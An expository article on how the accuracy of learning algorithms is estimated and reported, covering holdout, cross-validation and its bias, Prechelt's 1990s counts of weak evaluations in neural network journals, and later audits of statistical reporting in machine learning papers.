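# Evaluating neural network learning algorithms: cross-validation, the bootstrap and the reporting failures found in the 1990s

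## What it means to measure a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a set of examples and returns a trained model. In a classification task, each example has a label, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a tumour, and the trained model is a classifier, a function that assigns a label to any new example. Researchers have invented many learning algorithms, and they usually argue for a new one by training it and an older one on the same data and seeing which makes fewer errors.

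Such experiments were necessary for neural networks because, as Prechelt (1996) noted in *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, no theory could predict quantitatively how a new algorithm would compare with known ones. Prechelt then measured how little experimental evidence was being published in journals. Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, tested the two main methods for estimating accuracy when data are scarce. Both studies rely on a few ideas about what such an experiment measures and how far its result can be from the truth.

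### Neural networks and small datasets

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Input units hold the attributes of an example (for a tumour, the thickness of a clump of cells or the uniformity of their size), output units give the answer, and hidden units sit in between. Every connection between units has a weight. A unit multiplies each output it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation, the training method in wide use by the early 1990s.

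Training starts from small random weights. A forward pass computes the network's outputs, and the squared differences between these and the desired outputs give the error. A backward pass then works back from the output layer, using the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats, often more than a thousand times. The starting weights have to be random because hidden units with identical weights would receive identical adjustments and stay identical. This randomness means that two training runs on the same data can produce different networks.

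In one demonstration, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical. The training set contained all 64 possible inputs, so there were no new examples to test the network on. In real problems, however, the available examples are a small sample of those the classifier will face later, and its performance on the later ones is what matters.

The samples were often very small. *Proben1* (Prechelt, 1994), a collection of test problems for neural networks, included 214 splinters of glass to sort by type, 364 horses with colic, 699 breast tumours and 768 people tested for diabetes. The rarest of the six glass types has nine examples. Prechelt remarked that examples for such diagnosis tasks are expensive, since each one is a patient, an animal or a chemical analysis. A researcher must divide a few hundred cases into separate training and test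 sets, with enough cases in each.

Prechelt divides the data in three. The training set is the part used to fit the weights. The validation set is for choosing settings, such as when to stop training: a network that trains for too long starts to fit peculiarities of its training examples, so of two networks the one with the larger training error may well be the better. The test set serves only to report accuracy, and no information about it may reach the training process in any form. The reason is practical. Someone applying the algorithm for real has no labels for future cases and cannot adjust the network to them, so, as Prechelt (1995), in *Some Notes on Neural Learning Algorithm Benchmarking*, argued, a researcher who tunes on the test set is measuring a procedure that nobody could carry out. (Confusingly, the *Proben1* report uses the name "cross validation" for checking a network on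 the validation set. Kohavi and most later writers keep that name for a method in which the parts of a dataset take turns as the test set.)

### One classifier, or the algorithm that produced it

The true accuracy of a classifier is the probability that it correctly labels a new example drawn from the same source as the training data. This is a property of one trained model. A learning algorithm has no accuracy in that sense, because it returns a different classifier for every training set.

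Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to explain the difference between evaluating a classifier and evaluating a learning algorithm. The first is an instrument that classifies blood cells. The company collects a large number of cells, has an expert label them, trains a classifier and builds it into the instrument. Customers will only ever use this one classifier, so the company needs to know its accuracy. The second is an email program that filters junk mail. Each user flags unwanted messages, and a learning algorithm inside the program periodically updates the filter from that user's own examples. The company ships the algorithm in this case, so it needs to know how good the resulting filters will be on average, over thousands of mailboxes it will never see.

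Suppose an algorithm, trained on five different samples of 200 examples, returns classifiers with true accuracies of 91%, 84%, 89%, 90% and 86%. Each figure belongs to one classifier. The algorithm's accuracy at this training-set size is the average over all the samples of 200 that the source could supply, for which the mean of these five, 88%, is a rough guess. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write the same relation in terms of error. If R(f) is the expected error of a fitted model f, the error of algorithm A at training-set size n is

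R_n(A) = E[R(f_n)],

where f_n is the model that A returns from n random examples, and the average E runs over the draw of those examples and over any random choices A makes. The n matters: an algorithm that does well with 200 examples need not be the better choice with 20,000.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) point out in *Cross-validation* that a practitioner about to deploy a model mostly wants R(f), while a researcher comparing methods may want R_n(A). Papers often fail to distinguish the two. Luo and Barber give the example of a paper that makes a claim about an algorithm, "Logistic regression performs well on this problem", and supports it with the test result of a single fitted classifier.

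Dietterich distinguishes eight statistical questions within one application domain, according to whether they concern a classifier or a learning algorithm, whether the aim is to estimate accuracy or to choose the better of two candidates, and whether data are plentiful or scarce. The easiest is estimating the accuracy of a single classifier when data are plentiful. One sets some data aside, tests the classifier on them and computes a confidence interval. This works for any classifier, even a set of rules obtained by interviewing an expert.

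When data are scarce, the final classifier needs every example for training, which leaves none to test it. Researchers then commonly estimate how accurate the algorithm's classifiers are when trained on sets of about this size, and use that figure as the accuracy of the classifier they have. Kohavi's study examines how to estimate an algorithm's accuracy from a small dataset, and Dietterich's own tests address how to choose between two algorithms using a small dataset. Both require holding some examples out of training, so each run trains on only part of the dataset, nine-tenths with some methods and half with others. The results apply to training on the full dataset only if accuracy changes smoothly with the size of the training set. Dietterich says this usually holds in practice, though there are known exceptions.

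A researcher with plenty of data can measure an algorithm more directly by keeping one test set, splitting the rest into several training sets that share no examples, training on each, and averaging the results. This takes a lot of data, and Luo and Barber prove that the requirement is hard to avoid for any test that treats the algorithm as a black box, meaning that the test may run the algorithm any number of times on any data but may not analyse how it works. No such test can do much to establish that an algorithm's error is below a given threshold unless the number of available examples is many times the training set size n. With the 214 glass splinters, firm conclusions would be limited to training sets of perhaps a couple of dozen.

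The ninth question in Dietterich's scheme is which of two algorithms will do better on new domains, given their results on several others. He calls it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". It is also what many readers of a paper on a new algorithm most want to know.

### Bias, variance and holdout

An experiment estimates a true accuracy, and the estimate can be off in two ways. Its bias is its average over many repetitions of the experiment, minus the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 90% and the estimates would average 87%, the bias is −3 points and the estimate is pessimistic. An estimate that is too high on average is optimistic. The variance measures how much the estimate would change between repetitions with other data or other random choices, and is defined as the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean.

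Accuracy on the training examples, called resubstitution accuracy, is the standard example of optimistic bias. If a classifier memorises two-class training data whose labels are coin flips, its resubstitution accuracy is 100% but its true accuracy is 50%.

Bias does less harm when the aim is only to rank candidates, as long as it is the same for every candidate. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If the estimates are all 10 points too low, the order is still right. Variance, however, can reverse the order by chance.

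The simplest remedy for the optimism of resubstitution is holdout: split the data once, train on one part and test on the other. Two-thirds for training and one-third for testing is a common choice. How precise is the result? Kohavi treats each test example as a trial that ends in a correct or an incorrect prediction. Let the classifier's true accuracy be a, and score each prediction 1 if correct and 0 if not. The score has mean a, and its variance is

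a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)(0 − a)² = a(1 − a).

With h independent test examples the variances add up, so the number of correct predictions has variance h·a(1 − a). The measured accuracy is that number divided by h, and dividing a quantity by h divides its variance by h². This leaves a(1 − a)/h, and the standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is its square root:

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/h).

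For a classifier that gets 90% of 1,000 test examples right, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. For reasonably large h the deviations follow a normal curve, and 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, so the 95% interval is about ±1.9 points. (The true a is unknown, and the calculation puts the measured accuracy in its place. Kohavi avoids this by solving a quadratic equation for the two ends of the interval, a refinement that matters mainly for small test sets.)

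A thousand test examples were a luxury. In Prechelt's collection a quarter of each dataset is the test set. If a classifier scored 90% on each of the problems below, the formula would give these intervals:

| Problem | All examples | Test examples (about) | Standard error, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 53 | 4.1 | ±8.1 |
| Horse | 364 | 91 | 3.1 | ±6.2 |
| Cancer | 699 | 175 | 2.3 | ±4.4 |
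| Diabetes | 768 | 192 | 2.2 | ±4.2 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 2,031 | 0.7 | ±1.3 |

On the glass problem, then, a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 82% and 98%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of h, so halving it would take four times as many test examples, which would use up the entire glass dataset.

Every example moved into the test set is lost to training. Most algorithms do better with more examples, so a classifier trained on two-thirds of the data tends to be worse than the final one trained on all of it, and holdout therefore tends to underestimate the final classifier's accuracy. Raschka illustrates the trade-off between training and test set size with a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species. Fifty random splits into 75 training and 75 test flowers gave an average accuracy of 95%. Fifty splits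 with only 15 test flowers gave an average of 96%, but the results varied more from split to split.

A subtler fault is that the two parts of a split are not independent, since if one has too many examples of a class, the other has too few. Kohavi demonstrated this on the same irises, 50 of each species, with an algorithm that always predicts the most common species in its training set. It should score 33.3%, but the average estimate over 500 holdout splits was clearly lower, because the species most common in the training part is always underrepresented in the test part. A stratified split, which keeps the class proportions about equal in both parts, removes this error. It doesn't address Kohavi's broader complaint that holdout wastes data, since a third of the examples are never used for training. Cross-validation and the bootstrap use the same examples repeatedly to get more out of them.

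### Four sources of variation

The binomial interval applies only to a single, already trained classifier. Chance can affect a comparison of algorithms in other ways, and Dietterich lists four sources of random variation.

The formula describes one source of variation, the choice of test data. Two classifiers with equal true accuracy will usually score differently on a given test set, and the gap can be larger when the set is smaller. The choice of training data also matters. Some algorithms, such as decision trees, can return a very different classifier when a few examples are added or removed, so one algorithm may beat another on a given training set even though the two are equal on average. A third source is randomness inside the algorithm. Dietterich's example is backpropagation, which starts from random weights, so a new start is likely to produce a different classifier even with the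 same training data. The last source is mislabelled examples. If a random 5% of the test labels are wrong, no algorithm can be expected to get below 5% measured error.

A researcher can account for variation from the test data and labelling errors by considering the size of the test set. To account for variation from the training data and the algorithm's internal randomness, the researcher has to run the algorithm several times and measure how much the accuracy of the resulting classifiers varies. If two networks, each trained once, differ in accuracy by more than test-set chance can explain, there is good evidence that one network is better than the other. The algorithms may still be equally good, because the gap could come from a lucky training set or lucky starting weights.

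## What neural network papers reported in 1993 and 1994

A researcher has to test an algorithm on several datasets to find out whether its advantage holds beyond one. Prechelt suspected that many researchers who published neural network articles did much less than that. To check, he counted how many problems each article's algorithm had been tested on and how many known algorithms it had been compared with.

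### An earlier count, by the page

Prechelt had already taken part in a broader survey at the University of Karlsruhe. In *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science*, Tichy, Lukowicz and colleagues (1995) sorted 403 research articles, most of them from computer science, by their main contribution. Many proposed a design or model whose merits nobody can prove formally, such as a software tool. For these, the four researchers estimated how much space each article gave to experiments. They treated space as a rough sign of quality, reasoning that authors and reviewers give more of it to what they think is important, but conceded that they had not validated this assumption.

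In a random sample of papers that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 1993, 15 of the 35 design articles (43%) had no experimental evaluation. In the journal *Neural Computation*, which the researchers included for comparison, only 6 of the 49 design articles (12%) had none, and 69% gave more than a fifth of their space to experiments, about the same share as in a journal of optical engineering.

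Neural network research looked healthy by this measure, but an author can spend five pages on one toy problem, and some of the 49 articles were not about learning algorithms. Prechelt's own study covers only articles about learning algorithms, and he counted problems and rival algorithms instead of pages.

### What counted as a problem

He classified 414 articles from 1993 and 1994 in four of the oldest and best-known journals in the field, *Neural Networks*, *Neural Computation*, *Neurocomputing* and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*. In 122 articles, the main contribution was a set of proofs. Another 57 modelled natural nervous systems, 16 dealt with hardware, and 29 were surveys or fitted no other category. The remaining 190 articles formed his sample, of which 175 proposed a learning algorithm for practical use and 15 compared known algorithms or applied them to a particular field.

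His rule for borderline cases was "If in doubt, leave it out". An article not intended to present a practical algorithm didn't need a proper evaluation, so including it would have made the field look worse than it was. He also left out the short notes and letters that two of the journals print, because they have no room for a full experiment.

Prechelt then sorted the test problems into three kinds:

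- **Artificial** problems have data from a simple logical or arithmetic formula. One example is parity, where the network must say whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. The symmetry task of Rumelhart and colleagues would also belong here.
- **Realistic** problems have synthetic data too, but the data come from a model that resembles something real. He accepted only detailed models of physical systems (a robot arm, or a pole balanced on a moving cart), chaotic processes, and random processes such as mixtures of bell curves.
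- **Real** problems consist of observations of the physical world, like the glass splinters and tumours of *Proben1*.

In his view, artificial problems can illustrate an algorithm but cannot evaluate it. Realistic problems are useful because the researcher knows their properties exactly and can find out which properties suit the algorithm. Real data contain errors, noise and unexpected features, as a user's data will. Only a result on a real problem is sure to have some practical relevance, though perhaps just for that problem.

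The counting rules were generous. Any quantitative result on a problem counted, even learning speed or error on the training set, so a problem could count even if the network had only memorised its training examples. The same problem with and without added noise could count as two problems. A known algorithm counted as a comparison if the authors compared it with at least one of the new algorithms in their article.

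### The results

*A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1994), the first version of the 1996 article, covered 113 articles from *Neural Networks* and *Neural Computation*. The 1996 article added the other two journals.

| Share of articles with | 1994 version (113 articles) | 1996 version (190 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| no experiment at all | 4% | 3% |
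| more than two problems of any kind | 25% | 33% |
| more than three problems of any kind | 9% | 15% |
| no realistic problem | 59% | 57% |
| no real problem | 70% | 65% |
| neither a realistic nor a real problem | 34% | 29% |
| more than one real problem | 6% | 8% |
| more than three real problems | 0% | 0% |
| no comparison with a known algorithm | 34% | 33% |
| comparison with more than two known algorithms | 19% | 19% |

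The missing comparisons would have mattered less if everyone had used the same problems in the same way, because readers could then have looked up the rival's result elsewhere. But two articles rarely published comparable results for the same realistic or real problem. For one article in three, Prechelt wrote, the evaluation "would better be called a naval inspection". (He presumably meant navel.)

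He then proposed a "very modest standard" requiring at least two realistic or real problems and at least one known algorithm for comparison. Of the 190 articles from leading journals, 78%, or about 148, failed it. The figure in the 1994 version was 82%. The lower figure comes from adding two journals, where the failure rate works out at about 72%, to the earlier sample, so it is not a sign of progress.

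The 1994 report has an appendix with the counts for every article. Of the 113 articles, 84 used fewer than two realistic or real problems and 41 did not compare their algorithm with a rival. Because 32 articles had both faults, 93 failed in total. *Neural Computation* had looked good in the count by pages, but 29 of its 37 algorithm articles (78%) failed, compared with 64 of 76 (84%) in *Neural Networks*.

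The standard is rough. One 1994 article in *Neural Computation* used twelve artificial problems and one realistic one, and compared its algorithm with five known methods. It fails the standard because it has no second realistic or real problem. Yet an author could pass by simulating a single robot arm with and without noise and comparing only the training error with that of one old algorithm.

### What a low count proves

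Prechelt judged an evaluation weak if it used only one problem or compared the algorithm with no other, however carefully it was run. Results on one problem reveal little about results on others, and an error rate means little without another to compare it with. He did not take high counts of problems and comparisons as proof of a good evaluation, because the problems may be irrelevant or biased, the performance measure may be the wrong one, or the description may leave out much of the set-up. The counts also don't cover the sources of variation that Dietterich lists, or show whether authors tuned their networks on the test set, which Arthur Flexer examined in a separate survey of 1996.

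Prechelt wrote in 1994 that low numbers "prove that the quality is low", but by 1996 had weakened this to "strongly suggest". The weaker wording is better, because a low count can have a good reason. Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, warned against holding every article to the standards of a comparative study. Some articles introduce a creative idea or show that a method is feasible, and demanding rigorous comparison at that stage could suppress original work and encourage narrow, incremental studies.

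Prechelt anticipated six objections, several of them about algorithms that are special in some way. One is that an algorithm for a narrow field cannot be tried on a wide variety of problems. He replied that he was counting problems, not judging their variety, and that even a narrow field offers more than one, such as the same task with data at a much finer resolution. That is enough to defend a threshold of two problems, but two versions of one task are poor evidence about anything outside the field.

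Prechelt argued that if no other specialised algorithm exists, authors should compare theirs with a general-purpose one to show how much the specialisation gains. This is hard to dispute, since the comparison takes little effort, although a general-purpose method may be easy to outperform. He accepted that there may be nothing to compare with if nobody has solved the problem before, but he reported finding no clear instance of this in the whole sample.

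He was stricter about totally new approaches. If the authors think their approach is useful, he argued, a comparison is the best way to find out, and if they don't claim it is useful, the article does not belong in his sample. This is right for articles that claim an improvement, but less convincing for the creative ideas Salzberg discussed, whose authors may hope their work is useful without yet claiming it. Still, the standard requires only two problems and one rival algorithm, far less than a full comparative study.

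Prechelt's weakest reply was to the objection that thorough evaluation is too much work. He argued that the work has to be done because an algorithm is not a proper scientific contribution if too little is known about its behaviour. This argument does not reduce the work, but some of his recommendations would. He wanted public collections of test problems, such as his own *Proben1*, and standard experimental set-ups and formats for results, so that each author would have less to prepare and could reuse other people's results. He also asked researchers to set aside resources for evaluation, and editors to reject articles that fell short.

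### One reader, no second opinion

The last objection was that the data must contain many errors. Prechelt agreed that there were probably some. He had classified the articles carefully but alone, with no double-checking. He argued that the conclusions would hold even with a rather large margin of error.

The earlier survey by Tichy and colleagues gives an idea of how large the margin of error might be. Two or four people independently classified some of the same articles, and 93 of the 468 pairs of classifications (20%) differed. About a quarter of the disagreements were over whether an article was theory or an untested design, and another fifth were over whether a simulation counted as an experiment. Prechelt had to make similar decisions about which articles presented an algorithm and which synthetic data were realistic. Leaving out borderline articles makes mistakes about algorithms less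 harmful. To judge synthetic data, he had only his short list of acceptable sources.

Suppose, then, that he misjudged a fifth of his 190 articles, and that every mistake made an acceptable article look unacceptable. Even under this very unfavourable assumption, only 38 of the 148 failures would be removed, and 110 articles, or 58%, would still fail. Errors could matter more for the smaller percentages. The 8% of articles with more than one real problem amounts to about 15 articles, so a handful of errors would change that figure noticeably.

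The publications contain two slips, neither of which changes the overall finding. The text of the 1994 report gives the share of articles that made no comparison as 34%, while its appendix gives 41 of 113, or 36%. Prechelt's conference paper on the same 113 articles, *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Neural Network Learning Algorithm Evaluation Practices*, gives the failure rate as 85% instead of 82%.

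### How the figures changed in citation

Salzberg's guide to the pitfalls of comparing classifiers introduced the survey to data-mining researchers but made two mistakes in describing it. Salzberg wrote that Prechelt had found that 29% of new algorithms "were not evaluated on any real problem at all". That figure is the share of articles that used neither a realistic nor a real problem. The share that used no real problem is 65%, so Salzberg's version makes the journals look much better than they were.

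Salzberg also wrote that only 8% of the algorithms "were compared to more than one alternative on real data". Prechelt's 8% is the share of articles that used more than one real problem, regardless of what they compared. He published no percentage for what Salzberg describes. In the 1994 appendix, 13 of the 113 articles (12%) used real data and compared their algorithm with more than one alternative. At most these 13 fit Salzberg's description, because the appendix does not record which alternative ran on which problem.

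### Later counts: real data and shared code

The closest successor to Prechelt's count is by Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*. They started from the 679 papers of the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and kept the 121 that presented a new method for learning from labelled examples in table form. Two of three reviewers read each paper independently, and the third read it when they disagreed. They found real-world data in 99% of the papers, compared with only 35% of Prechelt's articles. The samples differ in more than their date, but selection can hardly explain a gap this wide.

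The two counts' figures for comparisons with rival algorithms are harder to set side by side, because Prechelt accepted any known algorithm, while Király and colleagues required a justified comparison with the state of the art, which 55% of the papers had. Király and colleagues also found that 91% of papers had no uninformed baseline, meaning the score of a method that simply guesses. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether an accuracy of 80% is better than the result of always naming the most common class.

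Experiments have also grown. By October 2026, Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, had used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items, such as molecules or citations. That is an average of about 31 results per paper, where a result is one method's score on one dataset. Prechelt's minimum standard of two algorithms on two problems would produce four. The true average is probably higher, because in a check on ten papers the extraction found only 64% of the results, although 99.2% of those it extracted were correct.

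Not all papers test so broadly. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, and found that they used between one and 365 datasets each. In *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, most of the findings from the 2025 meeting of ICLR, another leading conference, rest on one dataset and one model. However, a finding is a smaller unit than the one Prechelt used, because one paper can contain up to five findings.

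Code is also easier to get. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten read ten papers from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of the computer vision conference CVPR and found that seven had openly available code. Prechelt did not count shared code, so there is no 1990s figure for comparison. However, Destefanis and colleagues judged that almost half of the defect-prediction papers gave too little information for others to reproduce them without difficulty.

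### Later counts: uncertainty and statistical tests

There is less evidence about how often papers reported uncertainty. None of the ten papers that Trosten read had an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test. Five were the most cited of those years and five were drawn at random from the 200 most cited, so the sample provides some evidence about influential work. But it is tiny and covers one field, and Trosten was the only reader, limits that he states himself. Even if all ten had been drawn at random, finding none would be compatible with up to about 26% of papers having an estimate or test, because at that rate ten random papers would all lack one about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

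Later surveys have covered more papers. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers on classifying images or outlining structures in them, all from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models.

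| Count | Papers | Report uncertainty | Use a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Király and colleagues | 121, NeurIPS 2017 | 32% (confidence intervals) | 3% |
| Trosten | 10, CVPR 2016–2020 | none | none |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 347, MICCAI 2023 | fewer than half | 13% (classifying), 10% (outlining) |
| Destefanis and colleagues | 101, defect prediction, 2019–2023 | not counted | about 45% |
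| Bean and colleagues | 445, language-model benchmarks, 2018–2024 | 16% (uncertainty or a test) | included at left |
| Ritzert | 885, graph learning | 36% in 2017, about 80% since 2022 (standard deviations) | not counted |

These percentages do not form a trend, because they come from different fields and use different definitions. Ritzert, for instance, counts a paper as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results have one. Prechelt did not record whether papers reported uncertainty or statistical tests, so there is no baseline from the 1990s. Only Ritzert tracked papers over time. The share reporting standard deviations rose steeply and then levelled off, with about one paper in five still giving none.

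Some of these counts were coded more reliably than others. In the medical imaging study, pairs of researchers extracted the data independently, and two other colleagues settled conflicts. Bean and colleagues had a second person review 46 of their papers, and the mean agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate for specialists using written questions, which is another reason to treat percentages from a single reader as approximate.

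Without a significance test, readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Christodoulou and colleagues found that more than 80% of papers in their field claimed that a new method outperformed older ones, but the median lead over the runner-up was about one percentage point. The median test set for classification had 500 images. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is more than the typical lead.

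They then calculated, for each paper with enough information, the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. Only 43 of the 126 classification papers gave the numbers the calculation needs, so the 86% describes the better-documented third. The calculation also depends on how often two methods are right about the same images, which papers almost never report. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other experiments, and their conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values. They found that a test set would have to be at least eight times the usual 500 images to support a lead of one point.

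NeurIPS now has a checklist that asks authors whether they report suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, answers yes and points to its 95% confidence intervals. The guidelines also tell authors to explain how they calculated the error bars and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Among the papers from 2017 that Király and colleagues reviewed, none that gave confidence intervals explained or cited the method behind them.

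An error bar can also leave out sources of variation. A researcher who trains a network five times from different random weights and reports the spread has measured only one of Dietterich's four sources. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) reviewed 85 articles on language processing. In more than half, the researchers either relied on one fixed seed, the number that determines the random choices, or compared methods by varying only the seed.

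A comparison with older methods can also be of little use if it understates their performance. Ritzert compared the scores that papers reported for older methods with scores already published for the same method and dataset. In 67% of the papers, at least one score was significantly worse than one already published. The rate per result, about 17%, is more informative, because a paper with dozens of results has many chances to include such a score and methods that share a name may differ in detail. Some of these shortfalls were large. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert examined, using the better published score would have closed at least half the gap between the older method's reported score and the best score on record for that dataset.

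## How cross-validation and the bootstrap estimate accuracy

Cross-validation and the bootstrap both train the algorithm many times on different parts of one dataset, using each example for training in some runs and for testing in others. The two methods differ in how they select training examples, and each gives a badly wrong estimate in some simple cases.

### Cross-validation on ten tumours

Suppose a dataset has ten tumours and one attribute, the diameter in centimetres. Five tumours are benign, with diameters of 1.0, 1.5, 2.3, 2.9 and 4.2, and five are malignant, at 3.7, 5.3, 5.9, 6.6 and 7.5. The learning algorithm is the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the training examples and gives a new tumour the label of the stored one closest to it in size. Its resubstitution accuracy is 100%, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

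For five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the tumours and deals them into five parts, or folds, of two. The first fold becomes the test set, the algorithm trains on the other eight tumours, and the researcher counts how many of the two the resulting classifier gets right. Then the second fold becomes the test set, and so on until every fold has had its turn. One possible deal gives these results:

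| Fold | Test tumours | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 benign, 5.3 malignant | benign, malignant | 2 |
| 2 | 2.9 benign, 6.6 malignant | benign, malignant | 2 |
| 3 | 1.0 benign, 4.2 benign | benign, malignant | 1 |
| 4 | 2.3 benign, 3.7 malignant | benign, benign | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 malignant, 7.5 malignant | malignant, malignant | 2 |

The estimated accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Each tumour was tested exactly once, on one of five classifiers that had been trained without it. The classifier that goes into use is a sixth one, trained on all ten tumours, and the 80% is an estimate of how well it will do.

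The procedure is fair only if each round repeats every step that learns from the data. If a researcher first uses all the examples to pick the attributes that best separate the classes, the labels of the test examples have already influenced the classifier. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) shows that even a step that ignores the labels can bias the estimate substantially, such as keeping only the attributes that vary most across the whole dataset before fitting a linear regression. Many people had made an exception for such steps.

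### Stratified, repeated, complete and leave-one-out forms

The split in the table by chance put two benign tumours in the third fold and two malignant ones in the fifth. Stratified cross-validation divides each class among the folds separately, so here every fold would get one tumour of each kind.

Dealing the tumours into folds differently can change the estimate. If the benign tumours of 2.3 and 2.9 cm are in the same fold, the 2.9 cm tumour's closest remaining neighbour is the malignant 3.7 cm tumour, so the classifier mislabels it and the estimate drops to 70%. The 5.3 cm tumour is also mislabelled if it shares a fold with the 5.9 cm tumour, and if both errors happen, the estimate is 60%. The tumours in each pair belong to the same class, so stratification never puts them in the same fold, and every stratified deal of this dataset gives 80%. On larger datasets, stratification doesn't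 remove all the variation between deals.

Repeated cross-validation randomly splits the examples several times and averages the results. As the number of repetitions grows, the result approaches what Kohavi calls complete cross-validation, the average over every possible test set of the chosen size. There are 45 ways to leave out two of the ten tumours, and the average accuracy over all 45 is 77.8%. With 100 examples and test sets of ten, there are about 17 trillion ways, so researchers settle for a few repetitions. Repetition reduces the variation caused by how the examples are split, but the estimate still depends on which ten tumours were collected.

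In leave-one-out cross-validation, every fold is a single example. It is always complete, since there is only one way to split a dataset into single examples. For the ten tumours, it means training ten times, each time on nine examples, and the estimate is again 80%. The number of training runs equals the number of examples, so Prechelt's diabetes problem, with 768 people, would require 768 runs, compared with ten for ten-fold cross-validation.

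### Why the estimate tends to be low

In k-fold cross-validation, each classifier trains on (k − 1)/k of the data, so the estimate is pessimistic for the same reason as a holdout estimate. The size of the bias depends on the learning curve, which gives the algorithm's accuracy a(n) at each training-set size n:

bias = a(n(k − 1)/k) − a(n).

Take an algorithm whose accuracy is 90 − 400/n per cent. With 100 examples it reaches 86%, and with 1,000 it reaches 89.6%. The biases would be:

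| Method | Share of data used for training | Average estimate, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples (points) | Bias, 1,000 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fold | 50% | 82.0% | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Five-fold | 80% | 85.0% | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Ten-fold | 90% | 85.6% | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| Leave-one-out | all but one | 85.96% | −0.04 | almost zero |

The bias is therefore a problem for small datasets, where the learning curve is still steep. Leave-one-out has the least bias, but Efron and Tibshirani (1997) found in *Improvements on Cross-Validation* that its variance can be high for some problems, and five or ten folds can then be the better compromise.

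### Origins, and another use of the name

Splitting a sample to check a prediction is much older than machine learning. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) traced the practice to a 1931 study by Larson, who randomly divided a sample of educational data to see how far a regression's performance fell on cases not used to fit it. In 1968, Mosteller and Tukey gave the first clear general description of leave-one-out cross-validation, which they said "squeezes the data almost dry".

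Stone contributed a single framework for choosing among predictors and assessing the choice. When the choice is itself made by cross-validation, assessing it requires leaving out a second example from each reduced dataset, which he called a "two-deep" analysis. Geisser independently reached the same method of choice and set out his version in *The Predictive Sample Reuse Method With Applications* (1975). Stone already knew about the pessimistic bias. He noted that the result strictly applies to samples of n − 1 examples, but thought this conservatism a minor drawback. He also preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he said "has a ring of excessive confidence about it".

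Neural network researchers of the 1990s often used the name "cross validation" for a simpler procedure, in which they trained a network on one part of the data and used a second part, the validation set, to decide when to stop. They never swapped the two parts. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) describes the textbook version. The researcher measures the error on the validation set every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), stops training as soon as this error rises, and restores the weights from the previous check.

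Real validation error curves can have many local minima. In one run on the glass problem, the validation error had 16 before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and the lowest was at epoch 205. A rule that stopped at the first rise would have missed it. Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules from three families. The first family stops when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a given percentage, and the second stops when the error has risen over several successive strips of five epochs. The third also considers how fast the training error is still falling, on the theory that a network still learning quickly may recover from a rise.

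Prechelt ran every stopping rule on 12 problems from *Proben1*, each split in three ways and trained with 12 network designs, for a total of 1,296 training runs. The slowest rules took about four times as long as the fastest and lowered the test error by about 4% in relative terms, for example from 10% to 9.6%. The fastest rules matched the best result of the run about 60% of the time, and the slowest about 80%. The networks never trained on the validation examples, which he acknowledged would waste data in a real application.

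### When leaving an example out gives away its label

Leave-one-out fails worse than holdout on Kohavi's iris example. An algorithm that always predicts the most common species in the training set should score 33.3%, but it scores 0%. Removing an iris leaves 49 flowers of its species in the training set and 50 of each of the other two, so the algorithm predicts one of those two and is always wrong. All 150 rounds have the same result, so the standard deviation between rounds is also zero, which Kohavi called an unjustified assurance that the estimate is stable.

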